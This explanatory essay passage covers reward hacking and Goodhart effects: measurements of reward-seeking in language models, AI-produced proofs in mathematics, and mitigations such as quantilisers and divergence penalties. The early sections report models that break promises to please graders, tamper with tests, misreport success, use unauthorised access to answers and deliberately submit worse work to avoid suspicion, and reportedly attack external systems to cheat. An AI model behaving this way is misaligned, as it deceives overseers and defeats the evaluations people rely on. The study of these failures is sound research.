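The late snapshot already broke close to 87% of its promises before it read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader wanted the task finished did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed that honesty earned reward. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that training had produced an honest model. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

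The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it tampered with the tests. The trained model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during reinforcement learning comes from a single run, and mostly from short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either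 that the model does not seek reward or that the method needs more adjustment. Olmo's training may also have differed in ways that matter. For now, there is good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but not that it usually does.

A gap also doesn't show why a model tries to please its grader. The model might want approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its parameters. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might aim for each of its actions to be reinforced, or might want developers to deploy it regardless of its reward. These aims could lead to much the same behaviour during training but different behaviour later. For instance, a model that pleases the grader only to protect some other aim has no reason to continue once the grader can no longer affect that aim.

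### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers use more reinforcement learning, because working out what a grader rewards is useful on almost any task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for such claims, measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, whether the trait is a narrow trick or a general strategy. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

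As a rough illustration, suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn reward if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 chances if there are 1,000. A model that learns to work out what each grader checks can use that strategy in all 10,000 attempts, however many kinds of task there are.

This complicates OpenAI's proposal to train systems like the CoastRunners boat on many racing games. Variety should weaken habits that suit only one game, but it does not by itself favour doing what the designers want over doing what earns points. Both strategies can apply to any game, and when they conflict, the system is rewarded for earning points.

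### Knowing the purpose and acting on the measure

The boat's designers never gave it a description of a race, and its training gave it no reason to form one. Today's coding agents read requests in plain language and can often correctly describe what the person wants. In a summary of their work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues describe asking a late snapshot of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data beside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

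In the test about promises, another late snapshot recalled that leadership treated any deception as a failure, but judged that the grader would fail an honest refusal. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and went ahead. The researchers chose these transcripts because they were striking, so they show what can happen, not how often. They also caution that a model's written reasoning often doesn't neatly match its actions. In another example, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so a model can make a correct choice for the wrong reason.

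Evidence from inside the models does not depend on what they write. Højmark and colleagues summarise findings from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments that were easier to hack differently from harder ones, and this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is stronger evidence than the monitor's because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

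OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about "meta" aspects of a situation as capabilities training continued. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model could hardly do this without some idea of what honest work would look like.

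Cheating remained common in 2026, according to the studies Rogero collects. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a harder version of SWE-bench. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's computer systems, which host AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often, but Rogero finds that the models' methods of cheating have become more sophisticated.

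Similar behaviour occurs outside tests. The research organisation Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for agents that misreported their success or weakened the checks on their work, and found severe cases in nearly 2% of sessions. That rate is far below those on benchmarks that invite cheating, but it could still mean a large number of sessions.

A coding agent may have information about the request, the developers' wishes and the grader's likely verdict all at once, so the description of a system with only a single objective in view is no longer accurate. The important question is which of these determines the agent's action. GPT-5 usually respected the task description once it had an accepted way to stop, so information about the task's purpose could guide its behaviour. The late snapshot of o3 was honest or dishonest depending on which it believed the grader rewarded.

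Maya also knows both the rules for winning and her reasons for inviting her friends, but she can let a newcomer off without a special prompt or a button marked "stop". The boat's designers struggled to express their purpose in a form the system could use. Developers of coding agents can now do that in a sentence, but that may not be enough. When METR asked for methods the task's designer likely intended, the rate of reward hacking was 95%.

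## Mathematics when proofs no longer require understanding

A program can pass every test and still fail on inputs that nobody tested, but a formal proof does not have that weakness. Mathematicians can write proofs in a language called Lean, and a computer then checks that each step follows from the ones before. If the check succeeds, the theorem holds in every case it covers, so this is about as good a measure of truth as there is. But mathematicians usually also want to understand why a statement is true, and a correct proof may be little help with that.

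### Why a solved problem used to signal a new idea

Until recently, people could rarely solve a famous problem without understanding something new. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) lists several things mathematicians want from research, including solved problems, new theories, trained students and a lasting community. These used to go together. When somebody solved a hard problem with a new technique, other researchers took up the technique, students learned it, and it often turned out to be useful elsewhere. Mathematicians could treat solved problems as a proxy for the other goals, which they seldom needed to spell out.

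Even failed attempts taught people something. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. The theorem implies that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another cube. He looked at the gaps between consecutive cubes, hoping to see why none of them was itself a cube, and then at the gaps between the gaps:

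| Row | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6 |

The last row is constant. He found by experiment that *n*th powers always lead to a constant row of *n*!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He never turned this into a proof of Fermat's theorem, but when teachers later covered the subject, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise.

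A calculation with invented numbers shows how AI can weaken the link between proofs and understanding. Suppose one research group in a hundred has an important new idea. Groups with such an idea solve a famous problem 20% of the time, and groups without one solve it 0.1% of the time. When a group announces a solution, the chance that it has a new idea rises from 1% to 67%. Now suppose every group has an AI system, and the success rates become 60% with a new idea and 50% without one. A solution then raises the chance that the group has a new idea from 1% to only 1.2%.

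Every proof in this example is correct, and nobody has cheated. The case resembles the causal mechanism that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Mathematicians used to produce proofs by understanding the problem, so producing proofs in another way need not increase understanding.

### Results of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) reports that an internal language model produced the result, which showed that solutions to the equations can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

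On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers, and it had been open for 167 years. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians confirmed that the proof had passed several proof-checkers.

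The proof came without a readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". At 100 pages a day, it would take nearly seven years to read. In August, Tao had written that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and they had one about three months later.

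### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using those problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

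The argument depends on what used to happen after somebody solved a famous problem. Other mathematicians discussed the solution, simplified it and connected it with earlier work, until ideally a textbook could present it to students. This took a long time and relied on people talking to each other.

The signatories think that producing answers quickly could damage this process. Supervisors often suggest problems to students mainly to develop their skills, and students don't develop those skills when an AI system supplies the answer. Companies often announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or cited the earlier work behind them. If no mathematician develops an idea that came from an AI system, people will not pass it on. The signatories also say that AI could improve real understanding, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control AI.

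In June, sixteen researchers had already issued a warning, the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union supports. Leiden University's summary lists the threats it identifies as unreliable results, poor attribution, dependence on expensive commercial systems, exaggerated claims, and loss of control over what mathematicians study. The declaration calls on mathematicians to disclose how they used AI and holds people responsible for the results, but it does not call for a ban.

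These rules mostly concern conduct, whereas the Fields medallists' complaint is about the goal itself. Mathematicians could disclose every tool, cite every source and still produce far more proofs than anyone can understand.

### Mathematicians who disagree

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the declaration. He describes a spectrum of attitudes, from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, to those who mainly want understanding and solve problems to reach it. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. The declaration calls understanding the primary goal, which seems to him to imply that many mathematicians, including himself, have the wrong temperament. Gowers also discloses that OpenAI has given him free early access to its models but has never paid him.

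If he is right, solving problems is part of the purpose for some people, not just a proxy for it. AI proofs may not give these people what they want. A mathematician may want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, or may want to be the person who works it out. Alpöge's proof settles whether it is true, but nobody else can now be the first to prove it. Someone who values the struggle, like C. Thi Nguyen's striving players, could still attempt a human proof, though the attempt may feel different once the answer is known.

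In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the declaration "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians have moved from geometric constructions to symbols, algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and fills thousands of pages, is already more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. On this view, verified machine proofs simply give them more to build on.

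The argument works well for results that people want to use. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding Alpöge's proof. The argument works less well for the proof itself. People wrote the classification, so somebody presumably understood each part at the time, even if nobody understood the whole. The 17 million lines of Lean may contain parts that nobody has ever understood.

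Timothy Nguyen also compares solving famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took great ingenuity and now takes a GPS receiver. Nobody misses the old methods. But GPS tells sailors what they wanted to know, which is where they are, whereas many mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely for the ideas they expected to find in it.

Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees in his reply that mathematics is about understanding, but thinks it naive to be surprised that companies have commercial goals. He also points out that universities have long rewarded output, with departments counting papers and citations and committees judging young researchers by their publication lists. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to press for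 changes in these rewards.

The Oxford mathematician András Juhász makes a related criticism in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He shares his colleagues' fears for their jobs, but says many recent statements confuse those fears with the aim of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, not to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

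### Whether AI will stay poor at explanation

Doğan also asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems but remain bad at explaining them. The declaration gives no reason to expect this. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, says the systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas", which go well beyond long calculations.

For now, the record on explaining AI-written proofs is mixed. Tao finds that these proofs often dwell on trivial steps, pass quickly over the most interesting ones, and neglect earlier work. In the newsletter *No. 031*, Torres (2026) describes a public repository where mathematicians revise OpenAI's write-ups to repair unclear proofs and incomplete citations.

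In *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, Ding (2026) tried to measure the difference by comparing AI accounts of results on 11 problems with 58 human papers about the same problems. Statistical models scored how much each text emphasised six aspects of research, based mostly on its words and phrases. The table gives the average difference in standard deviations of the human papers' scores. A positive number means more emphasis in the AI accounts.

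| Aspect | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Questions for further research | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

This seems to support the declaration, but there is another possible explanation. The AI accounts report solutions to problems or substantial advances on them. Many of the human papers probably date from when the problem was still open, and people who publish partial results have good reason to discuss the limits of their work and suggest what to try next. A fairer test would compare AI solutions with human solutions. The study also measures what the texts emphasise, not whether readers learn anything from them.

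Better explanations would address only part of the declaration. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, imagines a machine that understands its results, writes beautifully about them and asks good questions of its own. He argues that even this machine would not produce human understanding by itself, because people would still have to study what it wrote. He expects an explosion of new mathematics and, if people value understanding it, a greater need for mathematicians than ever.

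### From a proof to a textbook

In his essay, Tao works out what mathematicians want from problem-solving by considering one goal after another and asking what would go wrong if people optimised for it.

| Goal | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Solve as many problems as possible | Many of the solutions are wrong |
| Also verify the solutions | Nobody understands some of the correct proofs |
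| Also explain them clearly | Other mathematicians do not take up the results |
| Also have the community digest and accept them | There are too many results to work into a settled theory |
| Also make them part of the standard theory | Tao leaves open whether this list is complete |

The later stages are slow because they depend on people. AI might make the first stage ten times faster, but if the number of willing referees stays the same, most of the extra proofs will wait. Tao calls this a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. In a test called First Proof, mathematicians supplied ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. At least one of four AI systems, using models available in May 2026, solved seven of them to the referees' satisfaction, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The Erdős problems database already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs,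 many of which no expert has offered to check.

Tao identifies the danger as Goodhart's law and gives two reasons why AI is likely to trigger it. The first is that AI companies gain financially from achievements that are easy to advertise. The second, he argues, is that generative AI optimises for the appearance of a good answer, which makes it good at finding gaps between a measure and its purpose. This second reason applies more to informal proofs than to formal ones. The Riemann proof is correct and fully meets the criterion, so the problem is that features outside the criterion are neglected, rather than that the criterion is gamed. Those features compete for experts' time, much as features compete for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

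Optimising proofs for clear explanation can also go wrong. In a human proof, an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a sudden change of notation often marks a step that the author found hard. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his difficult papers. Polishing a proof until every step looks equally easy removes these signs of difficulty, so the result may be pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

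### Motivated explanations

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, accepts that proofs are losing their value as a proxy and asks what should replace them. In *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), he proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. These explanations mainly answer the question "how would you think of that?"

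| | Proof | Motivated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Come at the start | Come after the problem they address |
| Mistakes | Every statement must be correct | May begin with a natural but wrong idea and correct it |
| Scope | Why the theorem is true | Also why it is the right theorem to ask about, and how people use it |

The pattern that Gowers found as a boy shows how a proof can differ from a motivated explanation. A proof could begin by defining a difference operator and show that applying it to a polynomial of degree *n* lowers the degree by one and multiplies the leading coefficient by *n*. Applying it *n* times to *n*th powers therefore gives *n*!. A motivated explanation might start with the question about cubes, show that the first differences have no obvious pattern, and take differences again. The reader would then know what the operator is for before seeing its definition.

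Sanderson tests an explanation by asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from. This is more specific than asking whether the text is clear, and he says it works well enough in practice, but the answer is not quite yes or no. The answer also depends on the reader, since an idea that seems natural to an expert may seem to come from nowhere to a student. This dependence on the reader is the main reason no program can check an explanation the way Lean checks a proof. Sanderson says that avoiding subjective measures would mean avoiding the more human parts of mathematics.

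Motivated explanations could also fail as a target. They have some protection against the excessive polish that worries Tao, because they are supposed to show why the obvious approach does not work. But authors could invent false starts to satisfy the judges, and Sanderson's favourite form is openly called "discovery fiction". Readers can also feel that they could have found an idea themselves without being able to use it. The lack of an automatic check would slow down optimising for these explanations but not prevent it, because developers already train reward models on people's judgements of vaguer qualities, and language models learn to exploit the errors in those judgements.

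AI systems arguably still do worse than people at theory-building, asking questions and exposition. In his post, Litt argues that it would be unwise for universities to respond by rewarding those skills, because models improve much faster than universities change. If AI learned to write motivated explanations, an explanation would be no better evidence of its author's understanding than a proof is now.

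Even then, rewarding explanations would probably fail less badly than rewarding proofs. A good explanation helps its readers, whoever or whatever wrote it, whereas an unreadable proof mainly establishes that a statement is true. The proposal is weakest when explanations are used to decide whom to hire. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) suggest that hiring rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination. These test the person directly, though they take much more of the examiners' time and may favour confident speakers.

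### Who is doing the optimising

Tao's slides for his October lecture *Math 2.0* (2026) explain that AI developers prioritised mathematics because computers can check proofs, the work needs no physical experiments, and a great deal of good data is available. If a training reward depends only on whether a proof is correct, it does not favour a short or enlightening proof over a long and obscure one. But people chose that reward, and people decided that a famous problem was worth solving and when to announce the result.

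AI companies made those decisions. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, describes a race to show what the models can do by solving the best-known problems. Marco Gualtieri, a mathematician in Toronto, accuses the leading American companies in *Mathematics and the LLM* (2026) of trying to privatise scientific inquiry. A company may lose most of its interest in a famous problem once it has announced the solution, but most of the work that mathematicians value comes afterwards.

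The profession has a similar weakness, because credit for a theorem goes to whoever is first. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, published months before the autumn results, Bessis (2026) describes the best theorem of his career, which he announced in a remark on a conference slide and never wrote up. He hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone else to do so. Gowers spent about half his working time for some five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which Sanderson considers one of the best collections of motivated explanations. Gowers has said that having a Fields Medal made him feel freer to take on such work.

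The companies seem most responsible for the speed of the change and the rushed announcements, but stopping the race would not remove the problem. Tao notes that people increasingly need no special expertise to get solutions from AI, so any researcher whose career depends on theorems has a reason to use it, just as professional Go players had a reason to copy the programs' openings. Litt argues that the basic issue is the technology, and that mathematicians need a plan that does not depend on it disappearing. Mathematicians control what universities reward, though changing it would not stop companies from advertising. For some mathematicians, this change may also mean undoing value capture, if they have come to care about theorems as universities count them.

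### What has happened and what people expect

Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, with 6% crediting it with a substantial research contribution. These figures count disclosures rather than use, so part of the rise may reflect greater openness after the Leiden Declaration called for disclosure in June.

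There is much less evidence about training. *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) quotes a student at Berkeley who said they used to be highly motivated but no longer felt like making an effort, because the models could do everything. Another student asked to discuss the Navier–Stokes result because they needed "therapy". These conversations show that some students are discouraged, but not how many, or whether they will learn less.

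The most serious harms are still hypothetical. *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics* (Maggi, 2026) describes a possible "dark age" in which scientific output soars for a while as independent human research declines. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Litt tells a story in which AI far surpasses people at mathematics but progress stalls, though he says it is not a forecast. Both scenarios are plausible, because institutions built when proofs were scarce may cope badly when they are abundant. But a growing number of papers doesn't show whether people understand more or less. Ding suggests a more informative test, which is whether researchers reuse the methods in AI-generated proofs and pursue the questions those proofs raise.

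## Systems and rules designed to serve more than one aim

Mathematicians want proofs that are correct and that people can learn from, but a training reward for correctness covers only the first aim. The obvious remedy is to reward both. Developers of language models often use separate rewards for correctness, length, format and other qualities. Researchers have also tried limiting how hard a system optimises, building in uncertainty about its objective, and changing the objective itself.

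### Adding objectives

If *R*₁ is the main reward and *R*₂ a side reward, the simplest combination is a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂

KataGo adds a score term to its main reward, with a weight small enough that any win is worth more than any loss. Developers can instead set a minimum for the side reward and have the system maximise the main reward within that limit. Training algorithms often turn this back into a weighted sum, raising the weight while the system breaks the limit and lowering it once the system complies. *Correlated Proxies* objects that limits only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights.

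In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), Li, Woo and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and a side reward that was easier to earn. In one experiment, any response under 200 tokens earned the side reward. In another, any negative final answer earned it, to imitate a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the problems had negative answers. The table gives the results for a model with 4 billion parameters. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

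| Training reward | Solved, with brevity as side reward | Average length in tokens | Solved, with negative answers as side reward | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| Adjustable limit | 22.2% | 9 | 4.0% | 91.9% |
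| Side reward only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4.1% |

The failure of the equal sum is unsurprising, because it gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one. If a careful attempt succeeds 60% of the time, it earns an average of 0.6 units for correctness, whereas a short guess always earns a full unit for brevity. The developers cared more about correctness than brevity, but their formula gave the two equal weight.

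Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 should correct this, since the careful attempt now earns 0.54 and the guess little more than 0.1. But when the side reward was for brevity, the model still learned to guess. When the side reward was for negative answers, these weights worked for the 4-billion-parameter model but failed for a smaller one, which ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time.

Li and colleagues trace this to the training method, which compares several responses to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose none of eight responses is correct and two are short. If brevity adds *w* to a response's reward, the average is *w*/4 and the standard deviation is about 0.43*w*, so each short response gets a training signal of (*w* − *w*/4)/(0.43*w*), or about 1.7. Because *w* cancels out, training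 on problems too hard for the model favours short guesses just as strongly however small the reward for brevity is.

In the researchers' solution, shown in the last row of the table, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer scores 0.5 and a correct short answer scores 1. Training with this rule cut the average answer length by 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but lowered the share of problems solved by about five percentage points. The rule works only if one aim clearly takes priority and can be checked reliably. For example, if a coding agent can pass its tests by cheating, a rule like this will reward the cheating, and reward it more when the agent is fast.

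### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Early stopping and KL penalties limit how far training can move a system. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting each choice instead. Her quantiliser, published in 2016, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, perhaps weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by the stated objective and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, such as the top 10%.

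Suppose a head teacher might adopt any of 1,000 equally common plans for raising test scores. A program predicts how many points each plan would gain, and its predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The plan with the highest prediction is to leak the test, which would do as much harm as losing 100 points, but nobody has told the program about this harm.

| How the program chooses | Average predicted gain | Chance of leaking the test | Expected harm | Gain minus harm |
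|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all plans | 5.0 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| At random from the top 10% | 9.5 | 1% | 1 | 8.5 |
| At random from the top 1% | 9.95 | 10% | 10 | −0.05 |
| Always the best | 10 | 100% | 100 | −90 |

Choosing from the top 10% of plans makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour, so expected harm is also at most ten times as high. By MIRI's general rule, choosing from the top 1% can multiply expected harm by at most 100. The method's main attraction is that designers do not need to know which actions are harmful.

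Quantilisers need a safe set of ordinary actions to choose from. If harmful plans are common, multiplying their frequency by ten could be disastrous. Quantilisers also cannot do much that people almost never do, so they are poor at finding radically better plans. MIRI adds that they behave poorly in repeated games. Even in the school example, the risk builds up with repeated choices, and after 100 independent choices from the top 10%, the chance of having leaked a test at least once is 63%.

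*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks, training them to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forwards. A system that maximised the proxy leaned over and fell. A quantiliser that imitated the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations did much better than that system, and clearly better than one that imitated all the demonstrations.

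Quantilisers earned more true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks, but did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of them. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee requires a limit on how far an action's true reward can exceed its proxy score. It also assumes that the program can sample accurately from the best ordinary actions, but Carey's quantilisers had to learn from a limited number of examples.

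### Treating the objective as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, and remain uncertain about what the designer wants in others.

Their example is a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Its designer tests it on maps with grass and dirt, then deploys it where there is also lava, which the reward does not mention. The robot considers many possible true rewards, *w*\*, and asks how likely a designer with each one would be to write the reward it received, *w̃*, for the training maps *M̃*. Bayes' rule then gives:

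*P*(*w*\* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ *P*(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) *P*(*w*\*)

The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Suppose one candidate for the true reward ignores lava and another subtracts 100 points for touching it. Both produce the same behaviour on training maps without lava, so the designer's reward is not evidence for one over the other, and a robot that initially considered them equally likely still does.

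Suppose each step subtracts one point, and the target is 10 steps away through the lava or 14 steps around it. The lava route scores −10 under the first candidate and −110 under the second, while the route around it scores −14 under both. A cautious robot compares the worst score for each route, −110 and −14, and goes around.

In simulations, this method led robots into lava less often than following the reward literally did. It also helped when two sensors had always agreed in training and then disagreed about a new kind of terrain. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the two sensors to points and winning in the boat race.

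The method worked less well when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. The researchers suggest that the robot should ask the designer about cases where the candidate reward functions disagree. But this only helps if one of the candidates is close to the true reward, and more evidence about the existing candidates can't add one if the robot has no way to represent what matters.

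### Staying where the proxy works

The definition in *Correlated Proxies* starts from a similar observation, that designers choose proxies that work under some typical pattern of behaviour. In one of its simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, a sensible guide to traffic flow when people drive normally. A system trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

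The researchers use the χ² divergence to penalise a system for reaching situations that are rare in ordinary behaviour. To calculate it, they divide how often the new system reaches each situation by how often ordinary behaviour does, average these ratios weighted by how often the new system reaches each situation, and subtract 1. If blocked ramps make up one in 1,000 ordinary situations and one in ten of the new system's, they add 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the average. They add only 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46, to the KL divergence.

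The model that exploited a reward model's rare, enormous errors could lower its KL divergence by choosing larger errors less often. The same change raises its χ² divergence from about 100,000 to about 10 million, so constraining χ² divergence blocks this strategy.

The penalty covers the situations a system reaches as well as its individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed any single action, but over time it moved the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward in three simulations, each with its own units. Values closer to zero are better.

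| Simulation | Ordinary behaviour | Trained on the proxy | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalised system achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but 11% in the pandemic simulation. The pandemic proxy omitted the political damage caused by restrictions, and keeping a system close to ordinary behaviour cannot teach it how to reduce damage it does not measure. These results also somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers chose its strength by checking the true reward, which developers normally cannot do.

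Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a system for the worst true reward that is consistent with an assumed correlation, *r*. If the system raises the proxy by *p*, its improvement in true reward is at least

*rp* − √(1 − *r*²) √(χ² − *p*²)

with both rewards measured in standard deviations under ordinary behaviour. Suppose *r* is 0.6 and *p* is 1. If χ² is 1.25, the system is certain to improve the true reward by at least 0.2. If χ² is 2, it may lower the true reward by 0.2, even though the proxy has risen by the same amount.

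In the traffic simulation, the new method's worst-case score was about −268, compared with −19,600 for the earlier method. It scored lower on the true reward, at 12.70 against 16.91, although both methods scored well above ordinary driving, which scores zero. The new method reduced performance on the true reward somewhat in exchange for protection against other rewards that people might have had in mind.

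A worst-case score of −268 still doesn't guarantee that the system is better than ordinary driving. That score also depends on *r*, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues used 0.3 for traffic. When they trained a system assuming *r* was 0.9 and evaluated it at 0.3, its worst-case score fell to about −95,100. They recommend starting with a moderate value, which is sensible, but designers still have to guess *r*.

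### A chess program that predicts people

Sometimes the stated objective is the wrong one for the job. For example, a chess program that maximises its chance of winning is a poor practice partner for most people. Chess websites usually weaken such programs by restricting how far ahead they search, but this doesn't make them play like people. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) found in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that even weakened versions of Stockfish matched strong players' moves more often than weak players'.

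The chess program Maia learned to predict the next move a person would make. Its nine versions each learned from 12 million online games between players of similar strength. Maia's best version matched human moves 52.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for the best version of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and 41.1% for Stockfish. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players close to the level it was trained on. Looking ahead made the predictions worse, so Maia plays the move its network rates most likely, without searching.

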